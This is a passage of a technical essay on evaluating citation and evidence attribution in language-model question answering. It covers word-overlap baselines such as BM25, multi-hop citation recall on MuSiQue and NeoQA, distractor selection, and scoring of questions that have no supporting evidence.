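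On BoolQ-M, most models find the right paragraph whether or not they interpret it correctly, as one would expect if they were matching topics. This is an inference from Buchmann and Gurevych's data, not their finding. A model that read all 20 paragraphs carefully and then misjudged the relevant one would produce the same figures. Buchmann and Gurevych used one fixed set of source documents per question, so deciding between the two explanations would require asking the same questions with distractors about the same entity.

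The question's words alone should separate the evidence from random paragraphs fairly well, so BM25's low score on BoolQ-M needs a different explanation from the implicit evidence that Buchmann and Gurevych cite. Two details of their set-up could contribute. BoolQ's questions are in lower case ("is axl rose the new lead singer of acdc"), so if the software does not lower-case the passages, "axl" will not match "Axl". They also calculated the word frequencies on the training set, where many of the invented names in the test questions may never occur. Some programs give unknown words no weight, in which case those names would not affect the score. *Verifiable by Construction* avoids the uncertainty about capitals by stating that it lower-cases the text, splits it into runs of letters and digits, removes common words and stems the rest. Until someone reruns BM25 on BoolQ-M with such settings,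 68.3% should be treated as a lower limit on what word matching can do there.

### What high and low baselines imply

A strong baseline can change how earlier results are interpreted. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) provides an example from contributive attribution, which looks for the training examples behind a model's output. On earlier benchmarks, BM25 had often beaten the specialised methods because the supporting examples shared words with the output. The researchers replaced names in the supporting examples, for instance Microsoft with Google. On Llama-3.1-8B, BM25's top 50 then contained 31% of the supporting examples, against 63% for the best specialised method. The researchers conclude that attribution methods consistently outperform the baselines in this setting, but in their table a simple comparison of the model's internal representations, which they count as a baseline,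 also reached 63%.

A high baseline does not prove that the models use the shortcut. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this for natural language inference, the task of judging whether a premise supports a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, was 70% accurate on a standard dataset when given only the hypothesis, and 91% accurate when also given the premise. They then rewrote the premises of 300 examples that a simplified model had solved, so that the correct label changed. A system that ignored the premise would keep giving the old label. The full model got 76% to 90% right for five of the six kinds of change, but only 42% when the label changed from neutral to supported. It had mostly learned to use the premise, even though it could have done fairly well without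 it.

A low baseline score doesn't prove that a benchmark is safe from word matching either. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) added trivial patterns from the premise to a hypothesis-only model. The new model solved 15% of the examples that researchers had regarded as hard because the hypothesis-only model failed on them. BM25's 48.7% on MuSiQue is also the result of only one search with one query. A slightly more sophisticated program could find the paragraph that contains the answer, then search again with the rare names in it. In the coup example, it could take the word "Kinshasa" from document B and use it to find document A without understanding either document. Benchmark builders should try a few such programs before claiming that matching fails.

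### Splitting scores by overlap

An overall comparison also hides where a model does better than the baseline. Goo, Kim and colleagues studied this in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (July 2026), using 1,375 questions from QASA, a dataset of questions about AI research papers. The task was to find the passage that supports an answer. A hit means the system ranked a labelled passage first. Random choice would do this 3.3% of the time.

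They sorted the questions by the Jaccard overlap between each answer and its labelled passage, then compared BM25 with Gemma-4-26B, the best of the four open models they tested.

| Questions | Number | BM25 | Gemma-4-26B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-overlap half | 687 | 0.886 | 0.886 | 0.000 |
| Low-overlap half | 688 | 0.494 | 0.635 | 0.141 |
| Lowest quarter (part of the low half) | 344 | 0.299 | 0.529 | 0.230 |
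| All | 1,375 | 0.690 | 0.761 | 0.071 |

When the answer and passage share many words, Gemma has no advantage over BM25, a formula from the 1990s. Its lead comes entirely from the half of the questions with lower overlap, and mostly from the lowest quarter. Gemma gets 97 more hits than BM25 overall, about 79 of them from that quarter. On the other 344 questions in the lower half, BM25 scores about 0.69 and Gemma about 0.74.

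Two methods with equal scores can be right on different questions. Across all questions, Gemma alone was right on 177 and BM25 alone on 80. Together with the overall scores, this implies that both were right on about 869 and both wrong on about 249, so BM25 finds 83% of the passages that Gemma finds. On the roughly 426 questions where BM25's first choice was wrong, Gemma was right 42% of the time, far above chance. This last figure is useful to report for any benchmark because it shows how well a model does where simple matching fails. A benchmark builder can compute it from two lists of results without choosing an overlap measure.

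The split describes only one strong model, Gemma. Two Qwen3.6 models in the same test scored 0.51 and 0.52, well below BM25. With five picks, they still reached only 0.59, perhaps because they named very few passages. Gemma lost its lead over BM25 with five picks, as both scored 0.87.

### How the mix of questions changes the result

If a system's scores on high- and low-overlap questions stay fixed, its overall score depends on how many of each the benchmark contains. With h as the share of high-overlap questions:

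overall score = h × high-overlap score + (1 − h) × low-overlap score

For a benchmark with 90% high-overlap questions, BM25 would get 0.9 × 0.886 + 0.1 × 0.494 = 0.847.

| Share of high-overlap questions | BM25 | Gemma-4-26B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.847 | 0.861 | 0.014 |
| 50% (as in the split above) | 0.690 | 0.761 | 0.071 |
| 10% | 0.533 | 0.660 | 0.127 |

The same two systems score nearly the same on the first benchmark and far apart on the last. A difference of 0.014 amounts to about 19 questions out of 1,375. The 95% confidence intervals that Goo and colleagues give for their overall scores extend about 0.024 on either side, so a benchmark of that size could easily fail to detect that difference. Both systems score lower as the share of low-overlap questions rises, so adding such questions should lower scores as well as separate the systems more clearly.

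Publishing the scores for each group lets readers do this calculation for their own mix of questions. A company whose staff mostly look up exact phrases in manuals might have a mix close to the first row, and could reasonably choose BM25.

### Other reasons for low scores at low overlap

The split shows only an association, because questions with little overlap differ from the others in several ways, any of which could lower the scores or widen the difference.

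Jaccard overlap penalises long texts, so some questions may be in the low half only because their passages are long. The measure also does not account for the distractors. BM25 still finds 30% of the passages in the lowest quarter, nine times the rate of random choice, so shared words remain informative there. Splitting by the overlap gap, or by the rank of the evidence document, would better separate questions that matching can solve from those it cannot.

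Low-overlap questions may also require more reasoning. *QASA* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports that about half of the dataset's answers combine several pieces of evidence, with up to nine for one question. An answer composed from several paragraphs will usually share fewer words with each of them than an answer taken from one. These questions might be hard because they require combining evidence, not because the wording differs.

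Label quality could matter even more. For each question, Lee and colleagues showed their annotators the ten paragraphs that an embedding model, a kind of dense retriever, ranked most relevant. Annotators could choose other paragraphs only if none of the ten contained evidence. A supporting paragraph outside the ten could therefore remain unlabelled, and a system that picked it would get no credit. When experts checked 100 questions, they judged 90% of the answers correct and 87% well grounded in the source paper. After submitting their own paper, the researchers found more noisy cases and re-released the dataset with 244 of its 1,798 questions set apart as unanswerable.

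To see how much this could matter, suppose as an extreme case that 13% of the 1,375 answers (179) have no real support in their papers, that all of these are among the 688 low-overlap questions, and that both systems miss every one. On the remaining 509 low-overlap questions, BM25 would score about 0.67 and Gemma about 0.86, so Gemma's lead would grow from 0.14 to 0.19. Gemma would then score almost the same as on the high-overlap half, and bad labels would explain most of its apparent weakness on low-overlap questions. BM25 would still do much worse than on the high-overlap half.

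The true effect is probably smaller, since some bad labels must fall in the high-overlap half too. Annotators could measure it by rechecking a sample of labels from each half, and they should do this without knowing what the systems picked. To control for the other differences, a researcher can compare high- and low-overlap questions that have the same number of evidence documents and passages of similar length. If the gap between model and baseline persists within these groups, shared words become a much more likely explanation.

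## Questions that need several documents

When an answer depends on a chain of documents, the last document is usually much easier to cite than the others. In MuSiQue, the last document (hop 0) contains 97% of the answer's words on average, while the earlier documents contain about as few as the distractors do. Overlap with the question is not much better for telling evidence from distractors.

The documents in a chain also depend on one another. *BridgeRAG* (2026), which proposes a search method for such questions, treats a second passage's relevance as dependent on the information in the first. Someone who searches for the date of the coup starts from "DR Congo", learns that the capital is Kinshasa, and only then knows where the coup took place. Neither the question nor the answer contains "Kinshasa", so a program that compares each document only with those two texts will miss the connection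 between the documents.

### Partial credit

Citation recall gives credit for an incomplete chain. A program that always finds the last document and cites nothing else has a recall of 50% when the question needs two documents, 33% when it needs three and 25% when it needs four. According to *MuSiQue*, the evaluation set has 1,252 questions with two steps, 760 with three and 405 with four. The program's average recall would therefore be:

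(1,252 × 50 + 760 × 33.3 + 405 × 25) / 2,417 = 40.6%

It could do better by making its n remaining picks at random, where n is the number of evidence documents. The calculation that gave about 55% for two-document questions then becomes [1 + n(n − 1)/19] / n.

| Evidence documents | Questions | Last document only | Last document plus random picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,252 | 50.0 | 55.3 |
| 3 | 760 | 33.3 | 43.9 |
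| 4 | 405 | 25.0 | 40.8 |
| All questions | 2,417 | 40.6 | 49.3 |

BM25's recall on MuSiQue was 48.7%, almost the same as that of a program that matches the answer and guesses the rest, but BM25 reached its score differently. Buchmann and Gurevych report that it did less well than expected at hop 0, because the question's words outweighed the answer's, and better than expected at earlier hops. Its recall was even higher at hop −3 than at hop −2, probably because a chain starts from a name in the question, such as "DR Congo". BM25 gives a rare name a lot of weight, while ROUGE-1 counts it the same as "the". Two systems can therefore have the same average recall and cite different documents.

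### Complete sets and recall by hop

Benchmarks should also report how often a system cites all the evidence documents for a question, because a reader needs all of them to verify the answer. If the model cites only document B, the reader learns that there was a coup in Kinshasa, but still has to check that Kinshasa is the capital of the DR Congo. The program that finds the last document and guesses the rest would cite all of them for only about 6% of MuSiQue's questions, despite its recall of 49.3%.

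Buchmann and Gurevych do not report this share, but it follows from their counts of correct answers with incomplete citations.

| Model | Correct answers on MuSiQue | Filtered recall | Complete set cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1,658 | 87.0 | 69.6 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 1,559 | 80.5 | 53.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1,315 | 76.1 | 48.4 |
| Phi-4 | 877 | 75.4 | 45.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 715 | 49.1 | 11.5 |

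GPT-5.2 gave a correct answer with complete evidence for 1,154 of the 2,417 questions (48%), although its filtered recall was 87.0%. Llama-3.3-70B had about the same recall as BM25 and cited the complete set of evidence for roughly one in nine of its correct answers.

Incorrect labels probably explain only a small part of these failures. In *MuSiQue*, crowd workers marked the supporting paragraphs for 125 questions. Their most common choice had an F1 of 93.9 against the dataset's labels.

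Recall by hop is the share of questions for which the system cited the document at a given hop, so it shows which documents are missing from the citations. It is best to compute it separately for each chain length. Only four-document questions have a hop −3, so if chain lengths are pooled, a drop between hops could come from comparing different questions.

The order of the hops is also partly a convention, because not every MuSiQue question is a single chain. One question asks when the restaurant behind the word "McDonaldization" first opened in the country where Horndean is. One document identifies McDonald's and another places Horndean in England, and neither depends on the other. For such questions, separating documents that contain the answer from those that don't is more informative than numbering the steps.

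### Finding one fact or all of them

The same problem affects the search that supplies a model with documents. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) measured it in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* using MultiHop-RAG, a set of questions about 609 news articles. Each question needs two to four facts from different articles. They cut the articles into 6,296 chunks and ranked the chunks by how similar their vectors were to the question's. The top ten chunks contained at least one needed fact for 82% of 2,255 questions and all the needed facts for 19%. They contained all the needed facts for 8% of the questions that the dataset classes as inference. With the top fifty chunks, the overall figures were 98% and 57%.

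A gap like this can arise even when all facts are equally easy to find. If a search has an independent 50% chance of finding each fact, it will find at least one of two facts 75% of the time and both 25% of the time. With three facts, it will find at least one 88% of the time and all three 13% of the time. In a sample of 50 questions, Banerjee and colleagues' top ten chunks contained 49.6% of the individual facts, so this effect could account for most of the difference between 82% and 19%. Finding out whether the search misses a particular kind of fact would require measuring recall for each fact separately.

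Banerjee and colleagues also tested citations on those 50 questions. They gave three models from 2025 all the articles with the needed facts, plus 20 others, and required the citations to include every labelled line. GPT-5 answered 86% of the questions correctly, but it both answered correctly and cited all the evidence on only 28%. The figures were 82% and 8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 78% and 28% for Gemini 3 Flash. Models often gave a correct answer while citing only one of two required facts. The sample is small, and the measure may be unfairly strict, because news articles repeat facts and a model that cites a different sentence with the same fact gets no credit.

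### Too few citations

On CiteControl, Buchmann and Gurevych similarly found that language models' filtered recall is highest at hop 0 and falls strongly at earlier hops. When citations on MuSiQue were incomplete, all 18 models had cited too few documents on average, from 0.5 too few for Phi-4 to 1.7 too few for Llama-3.2-1B. Most of the documents they did cite were evidence, but models that came closer to the right number tended to have lower precision. GPT-OSS-20B fell short by 1.4 documents and 92.7% of its citations were correct, compared with 73.2% for Phi-4.

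The instructions asked for all paragraphs needed to verify the answer, so the models were not following a request for one source. But the prompt's format example may have contributed to the shortfall. It showed an answer with two citations, and a model that copied this number would cite one or two documents too few on longer chains. Separate results for each chain length would test this explanation, which predicts no shortfall on two-document questions.

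Models can often recover the missing documents with help from other signals. Buchmann and Gurevych combined the models' own citations with scores from their attention values, BM25 and Dragon. On MuSiQue, this raised filtered recall from 76.1% to 85.4% for Qwen3-32B and from 49.1% to 79.1% for Llama-3.3-70B. Dragon was particularly useful at the earlier hops, where it could use the question. Part of the gain must come from citing more documents, because the combined method always used all the citations it was allowed and the models alone did not.

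### Do the answer's words bias citations?

Buchmann and Gurevych suggest that a document containing the answer biases models towards citing only that document correctly, and that models cite better when no document contains it. Their evidence comes from NeoQA, where one article contains the answer to a two-step question, but the answer to a time-span question must be calculated and usually appears in neither article. For most models, filtered recall was higher on time-span questions than on two-step questions, at hop −1 and on average over both hops.

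The comparison with hop −1 is weaker than it looks, because the researchers assigned NeoQA's hops by overlap with the answer. Suppose that on multi-hop questions a model cites 90% of the documents that share more words with the answer and 70% of those that share fewer. Its average recall is 80%, and if its recall on time-span questions is also 80%, the two kinds of question are equally hard for it. Hop −1 would still be 10 points below the time-span average, because it includes only the document with less overlap from each question, while the time-span average includes both documents.

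For the same reason, the difference between NeoQA's two hops is not independent evidence about the effect of a document's place in the chain. It shows that models more often cite the document that shares more words with the answer. This result is relevant to the researchers' hypothesis, and the sorting did not guarantee it, since a model whose citations did not depend on the answer's words would cite both documents equally often.

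The comparison between the two averages does not have this problem, because sorting the documents cannot change their average. BM25 and Dragon, which retrieve by similarity, also give the comparison some support. Both had higher recall on the two-step questions than on the time-span questions, so the evidence for two-step questions was not harder to find by similarity, and something else must lower the language models' recall on them.

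The answer's words are one possible cause, but there are others:

- **The questions differ.** A time-span question describes both events, and a model needs both dates for its calculation. In a two-step question, one article may seem to be enough. An example from Glockner and colleagues asks what the author of an investigative piece with a certain hashtag questioned about a certification programme. If only one article in the set reports anyone questioning the programme, a model can answer from it without identifying the author.
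- **The prompt differs in how well it fits them.** The format example for NeoQA was a time-span question with two citations. It may have helped models more with questions of the same kind.
- **The filter may favour one kind.** A model that picks the right option in a two-step question without using the first article still passes the filter, and will probably not cite that article.

MuSiQue avoids the sorting problem because its hops come from the simpler questions that its builders combined. Recall is highest at hop 0 there too, so the general pattern does not depend on how Buchmann and Gurevych labelled NeoQA. But the last document in MuSiQue both contains the answer's words and is where the reasoning ends, so a model that cites only the source of its final step would produce the same result as one that matches words. MuSiQue also has no questions without an explicit document for comparison.

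A bias toward documents that share the answer's words therefore remains a plausible explanation, but these data do not establish it. A direct test would be to rewrite the last document so that it supports the answer in different words, then check whether the model cites the earlier documents more often.

### How MuSiQue blocks single-step shortcuts

Models could often answer multi-step questions in one step, and the MuSiQue dataset was designed around 2021 to prevent this. *MuSiQue* gives an example from HotpotQA, an earlier dataset. The question asks for the satirical novel that made the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect* famous. A model is supposed to identify Kurt Vonnegut first, but it can skip that step because the documents mention only one person known for a satirical novel.

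The builders started with pairs of simple questions in which the answer to one was a name in the other. They then tested each question for shortcuts:

1. They gave language models the first question without its paragraph, and rejected it if the models could largely answer it anyway.
2. They deleted the linking name from the second question, and gave models its paragraph and nine distractors. They kept the question if the models mostly failed, or found part of the answer without reliably identifying the paragraph.

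In the coup example, the question in the second test would be when the coup took place, without naming Kinshasa. If the documents mention only one coup, the question fails. Only 26.5% of the second questions passed, compared with 74.5% of the first questions.

These filters worked well against the models of the time. A model that could read only one paragraph had an answer F1 of 32.0 on MuSiQue, compared with 64.8 on HotpotQA. Without the filters, its F1 on MuSiQue rose to 59.2. The choice of distractors also mattered. A model that saw the paragraphs but not the question identified supporting paragraphs with an F1 of 66.4 when the distractors came from all of Wikipedia, but scored 0.0 with MuSiQue's own distractors, which are evidence for other questions.

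However, the filters test whether a model can *find the answer* without the earlier steps. A model that cites its sources may already have the answer, and the words in that answer then lead it to the last document. The builders measured how well a strong model could do by a shortcut, without connecting the documents. It found evidence more easily than answers, with an F1 of 63.4 for supporting paragraphs and 37.8 for answers. For HotpotQA, these scores were 93.0 and 68.8.

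The linking names are another shortcut. Each name is the answer in one evidence document and normally occurs in the next one too. The builders deleted these names from the search query for distractors, so they did not deliberately select distractors that contain them. This makes it easier for a program to use "Kinshasa" to search back from document B to document A. BM25 cannot do this in a single search.

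Baselines that score a whole set of documents can therefore be stronger than BM25. An early example is ROCC, which Yadav, Bethard and Surdeanu (2019) introduced in *Quick and (not so) Dirty*. ROCC ranks combinations of sentences higher when the sentences together cover more words of the question and answer and share fewer words with each other. On MultiRC, a dataset of questions about short passages, three sentences chosen by ROCC included 63.5% of the evidence, compared with 56.1% for BM25's top three. ROCC uses only word counts, so the improvement does not require understanding the text.

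ROCC's penalty for shared words suits evidence that covers separate parts of a question, but it may be wrong for chains. It would lower the score of documents A and B for sharing "Kinshasa", the word that connects them. For MuSiQue, a better baseline would reward pairs of documents that share a rare name missing from the question.

### Correct answers without the whole chain

Filtered recall is especially useful for chains, because a model that fails at an early step will often give a wrong answer and cite the wrong documents. On MuSiQue, Qwen3-32B's recall was 62.5% over all questions and 76.1% over those it answered correctly.

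The filter can let imprecise answers through. In CiteControl, an answer on MuSiQue counts as correct if its F1 with the reference answer is above 0.7, so "March 2004" would pass for "28 March 2004", with an F1 of 0.8. The filter can also change the mix of chain lengths. A program that cites only the last document would score 40.6% over all questions, but 50% if the filter left only two-document questions. A weak model whose correct answers are mostly on short chains could therefore get a higher filtered recall without citing any better. Reporting results by chain length avoids this.

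A correct answer also doesn't show that the model followed the chain. In *REALHOP*, Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max on 790 MuSiQue questions. With all the documents, the models answered 87.4% of the questions correctly on average. Removing one evidence paragraph lowered accuracy to 65.4%, while removing a similar amount of background text left it at 87.3%. Among questions that a model had answered correctly, removing a piece of evidence led to a wrong answer only 27.4% of the time, so MuSiQue's filters no longer ensure that a model needs every step.

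The models may have remembered the answer, found the same fact in another paragraph or used a surface cue. Tao and colleagues rebuilt the questions with new names, rewritten evidence and complete chains leading to wrong answers. Removing evidence then caused a wrong answer 94.4% of the time. The researchers changed several things at once, so the increase does not show how much of the original result was due to memory.

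Buchmann and Gurevych found that filtered recall on MuSiQue was higher for questions whose answers the model had memorised. They had expected memorisation to make citations worse, since the model has less need to consult the documents. To test for memorisation, they asked the questions without any documents and counted a question as memorised if the answer's F1 was above 0.7 and as not memorised if it was below 0.3. A model that already knows that Kinshasa is the capital of the DR Congo may recognise more easily that document A belongs to the chain. Memorised questions may also be easier in other ways, for example because they have fewer steps.

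Fictional documents largely prevent models from answering from memory, but models can still make lucky or informed guesses. GPT-5.2 chose the right option for 46.7% of NeoQA's questions without seeing any articles, far more than random guessing would give. Even with the articles, it could therefore have answered some questions correctly without using all the evidence.

Readers cannot tell from citations which answers a model took from memory. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replaced a fact in the source passages, usually a date, with a false one and asked the question again. If the model still gave the original fact, it had used its memory. This happened for 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims they could classify, depending on the model. Llama-3.1-8B attached a citation to 94% of its claims from memory and 98% of its claims from the passages. The researchers tested only small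 and medium-sized models from 2024, mostly on questions about single facts, so the rates may not apply to newer models or to questions that require linking several facts.

In an ordinary benchmark, the documents agree with the model's memory, so such answers pass the filter and their citations count as correct. Filtered recall therefore cannot show whether a model can report which documents it used. If a model answers the coup question from document B and its own knowledge of Kinshasa, it loses credit for not citing document A, even though it correctly cited the only document it used.

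To study that ability, researchers can remove each evidence document in turn and calculate filtered recall only for questions on which the model needed all of them. For the three models that Tao and colleagues tested, this would leave on average at most 27.4% of the MuSiQue questions they answered correctly, or about 190 of the 790.

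## Choosing distractors and testing questions with no evidence

The easiest way to change a benchmark's overlap gap is to choose different distractors. The questions, answers and evidence documents stay the same, so nobody has to write or label them again. The evidence documents' overlap doesn't change either, so the gap shrinks by exactly as much as the distractors' average overlap rises.

### Where distractors come from

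Builders usually take distractors from one of four sources. The gaps in this table are only a rough guide, because they come from the CiteControl datasets, which also differ in other ways.

| Source of distractors | Question gap | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Random paragraphs | Large: 0.45 in BoolQ-M | The subject alone identifies the evidence |
| The same document as the evidence | Smaller, because names and terms recur | The document states the fact twice |
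| Other articles on the same events | 0.13 to 0.21 in NeoQA | Several articles report the same fact |
| Documents retrieved for the question | −0.07 to 0.03 in MuSiQue | The search finds unlabelled evidence |

Random paragraphs very rarely support the answer, but few mention the question's subject. Banerjee and colleagues built a test of this kind from 66,834 unrelated one-sentence facts. One question asks which smart wearable was launched by a company based in Mumbai. The two facts needed to answer it are placed among sentences about a sculptor in Rome and a charity's winter supplies. With about 2,000 tokens of text (a token is a word or part of a word), every leading model they tested gave the right answer and cited both facts in at least 98% of trials. The researchers attribute these high scores to the distractors' different vocabulary. Sentences about other companies in Mumbai, or about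 other companies' wearables, would have made the test harder.

Paragraphs from the same document use the same names and terms as the evidence, but documents often repeat information. In another experiment, Banerjee and colleagues gave models paragraphs from scientific papers along with each paper's title and abstract. About 44% of the models' citations were to titles and abstracts. An abstract can paraphrase the answer, but the dataset, QASPER, never counts abstracts as evidence, so these citations got no credit. The researchers then changed the prompt to forbid citing titles and abstracts.

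News articles on the same events repeat each other even more. Glockner and colleagues could control this in NeoQA's fictional news because each article covers a chosen subset of the 20 to 30 one-sentence facts in an event's outline, so they know which facts it should contain. They checked the articles with a model that classifies whether a text implies a sentence. By this measure, 98.1% of the chosen facts were present and 92.2% of the others were absent. Builders who use real news have no such outline, so they have to read the articles to find out which facts each one contains.

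Documents retrieved for the question can bring the question gap close to zero. They are also the most likely to answer the question, since a good search engine is designed to find documents that do.

None of these sources narrows the answer gap much, and the gap is 0.87 at the last step of MuSiQue's chains. To close it, a benchmark needs distractors that contain the answer's words. For the coup question, a search for the gold answer would find documents about other events on 28 March 2004, which could serve as distractors. This doesn't work when the answer is "yes" or "no", and such a search is also especially likely to find documents that support the answer.

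### Retrieved and random distractors compared

*UNREAL* (Kinderman, Hoffer and colleagues, 2026) compared retrieved distractors with random ones on NoLiMa, a test that hides a sentence in a long text and asks a question that shares no keywords with it. For example, the sentence says that Stuart has been vegan for years, and the question asks which character cannot eat Brandade, a fish dish. The prompt always contained the passage with the evidence, plus either passages retrieved for the question or random ones. The retrieved passages lowered the score more than the same number of random passages did, and the difference grew with the number of passages.

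The retrieved passages probably resemble the question more than the evidence does, because NoLiMa removed the keywords that the question and evidence shared. Matching words would then lead a model away from the evidence. However, the experiment scored answers, and the effect on citations might be different.

The same paper reports a much larger effect that is harder to interpret. The model Nemotron-3-Nano had an accuracy of 1.0% when it read all 128,000 tokens of a NoLiMa text and 24.83% when it read only the passages that Kinderman and colleagues' method selected. Selecting passages removed distractors but also made the text far shorter, so the gain doesn't measure the effect of the distractors alone.

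The number of distractors matters too. Glockner and colleagues tested NeoQA questions with 0 to 80 irrelevant articles, in steps of 20. Most of the drop in performance came with the first 20 articles, after which scores were fairly stable. For the models they tested, all from 2024, a benchmark with about 20 source documents would show most of the effect of distractors on answers.

### Distractors that support the answer

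Even a small chance that each distractor supports the answer adds up over many distractors. If that chance is 1% and independent for each distractor, a question with 19 distractors has a 17% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁹) of containing at least one that supports the answer. At 0.1%, the chance is 1.9%. A model that cites such a distractor loses precision even though its citation is correct.

Even randomly chosen passages can include some that support the answer if there are enough of them. Kinderman and colleagues built a test with up to 100 million tokens per question, or about 700,000 Wikipedia passages. They first removed every passage labelled as evidence for any of the test questions, but this step doesn't remove unlabelled evidence. If one passage in 100,000 supported a given answer, the longest version of that question would contain about seven such passages.

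They used a stricter filter for the difficult distractors in their training data. They searched 21 million passages with BM25, using the evidence text as the query. They discarded the top ten results, which are typically near-duplicates of the evidence, and took 500 distractors from the rest. Benchmark builders could do the same, but they might discard the best distractors. In a small collection, the top ten could be most of the passages on the subject. If a benchmark needs only 19 distractors per question, people can read the top results and discard only those that support the answer.

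Documents labelled as evidence can also be only background. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* reports that many documents in ExpertQA and ASQA introduced the topic without explicitly supporting an answer, which led the researchers to drop about 500 examples from ExpertQA and 350 from ASQA. Such documents could make good distractors, but they would need another check first, because the paper notes that they may still guide a model to the right answer.

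### Building a no-evidence question

In the tests described so far, at least one document supports the answer, so they don't measure whether a model still cites a document when none does. No-evidence questions test this by using only distractors as source documents. The right response is to decline and cite nothing.

Random distractors make the absence of evidence easy to spot. If none of 20 documents mentions the DR Congo, a model can decline without reading any of them closely. If several mention the DR Congo, its capital or a coup, it has to check what each one says, and a false citation becomes more likely. A useful no-evidence question therefore keeps everything about the answerable version except the support:

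1. Take an answerable question and record each evidence document's length, position and overlap with the question.
2. Remove every document that supports the answer, including any that the labels missed.
3. Replace each one with a document on the same topic, in the same position, with similar length and question overlap.
4. Check that no document, and no combination of documents, now supports an answer.
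5. Give the model both versions with the same instructions, which must allow it to decline.
6. Score declining and citing nothing separately.

In the coup example, document B ("A coup attempt took place in Kinshasa on 28 March 2004") has 11 words and a question score of 2/11. An invented replacement, "A coup trial opened in central Kinshasa on 9 June 2005", has the same length and score. It also contains a date that a model could wrongly give as the answer. Document A ("Kinshasa is the capital of the DR Congo") scores 6/11, and so does "Lubumbashi is in the south of the DR Congo". Without function words, however, document A scores 3/4 and its replacement 2/4, so matching documents on both measures is worthwhile.

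The two scores in step 6 distinguish responses that a single score would mix up:

| Response to the no-evidence version | Declined | Cited nothing |
|---|---|---|
| "The documents do not say", no citation | Yes | Yes |
| "The documents do not say", citing the trial | Yes | No |
| "28 March 2004", no citation | No | Yes |
| "28 March 2004", citing the trial | No | No |
| "9 June 2005", citing the trial | No | No |

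The fourth response is the most misleading, because the answer is correct and only the citation is false. A model that knows the date from training could easily produce this response. The second response is a milder error, and some users may want to see the closest document. A benchmark's instructions should specify whether a model may cite a document when it declines to answer.

*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) uses a similar paired design to find the parts of a model that produce citations. The researchers ran each prompt twice on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, once with a short document that contained the answer and once with a distractor. The distractors were random factual sentences with the same type of relation and with subjects and objects of the same token length. This controls length and sentence structure well, but a random sentence will usually be about a different person or place. The model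 could tell the two versions apart by the name alone, which is why the distractors in step 3 should also have similar question overlap.

### A rule that always cites the best match

Suppose a benchmark has 100 answerable items, each with one evidence document, and 100 no-evidence items. A baseline that always cites the document sharing the most words with the question finds the evidence document for 90 of the answerable items, a recall of 90%. It also cites a document for each of the no-evidence items, and all 100 of those citations are wrong.

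A slightly better rule cites the best match only if its overlap is above a threshold. Suppose this rule cites a document on 95 of the answerable items and is right on 88 of them. Its success on the no-evidence items depends on the distractors. If they are random, few of them pass the threshold. If each removed evidence document has a replacement with the same overlap, the rule cites a document about as often as before. With invented but plausible figures, the numbers of correct items are:

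| Rule | Answerable | No evidence, random distractors | No evidence, matched distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cite the best match | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Cite the best match above a threshold | 88 | 95 | 5 |
| Never cite | 0 | 100 | 100 |

With random distractors, the threshold rule gets 183 of 200 items right using only word overlap. With matched distractors it gets 93, and no other threshold would get it above 100. If the rule cites a document on c of the answerable items, it can be right on at most c of them. It also cites a document on about c of the no-evidence items, so it gets the other 100 − c right. The total is therefore at most 100, the same score as a rule that never cites a document.

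A single average can hide all of this. If only 10% of the items had no evidence, the rule that always cites would score 81% overall. Glockner and colleagues avoid the problem with the harmonic mean of the accuracy on answerable questions (a) and on unanswerable ones (u):

combined score = 2 × a × u / (a + u)

The rules that always cite and never cite both score 0 on this measure. The threshold rule scores 91% with random distractors and 9.5% with matched ones. The test must include answerable questions because a model can get a perfect score on no-evidence questions by never citing anything.

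### NeoQA's missing-evidence questions

Glockner and colleagues tested models on questions with missing evidence on a large scale. Each question comes with all the articles published up to its date, as many as 120, and seven options, one of which is that the question is unanswerable. To create a missing-evidence version, they chose one fact needed for the answer and removed the articles that contained it. The other articles on the same fictional events remained, so the distractors were on topic. The figures are accuracy in per cent, and GPT-4 Turbo answered only a sample of 499 questions.

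| Model | Two-step, all evidence | Two-step, evidence missing | Time span, all evidence | Time span, evidence missing | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 14.3 | 14.3 | 14.3 | 14.3 | 14.3 |
| Phi3 mini | 79.8 | 3.1 | 21.0 | 27.4 | 12.9 |
| Phi3 medium | 79.7 | 16.6 | 53.8 | 17.1 | 19.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 79.4 | 41.7 | 67.3 | 62.1 | 53.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 88 | 25.3 | 84 | 58 | 42.4 |

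On two-step questions with all the evidence, Phi3 mini and Qwen2.5-32B look equally good. When evidence is missing, Qwen2.5-32B declines to answer 41.7% of the questions and Phi3 mini only 3.1%. On the combined score, which also covers questions with altered premises, Phi3 mini does worse than random guessing. These models are old by now, so the figures are weak evidence of what current models can do. But they show that a test with only answerable questions can miss a very large difference between models.

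Models found it hardest to decline when the documents contained the answer but not the fact linking the two steps, as when document A is removed from the coup example and document B is kept. In these cases, 69.7% to 90.7% of their errors came from answering as if nothing were missing. When the answer itself was missing, most errors came from choosing misleading options. When the linking fact was missing, Qwen2.5-14B mostly declined if given only relevant articles, but with 80 irrelevant articles as distractors it answered as if it had the fact.

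One would expect this from models that look for the answer's words and don't check the rest of the chain, though some may have made a reasonable guess from the remaining articles. The models could not have known the missing fact from training, because the events are fictional.

NeoQA's test differs from the procedure above in three ways. Glockner and colleagues removed articles without replacing them, which slightly shortened the text. They scored only whether models declined to answer, and ignored citations. In most cases some evidence also remained, so citing nothing would not clearly be right. A model could reasonably cite document B for the date of the coup and add that no document names the capital. Questions with partial evidence therefore need separate scores from questions with none.

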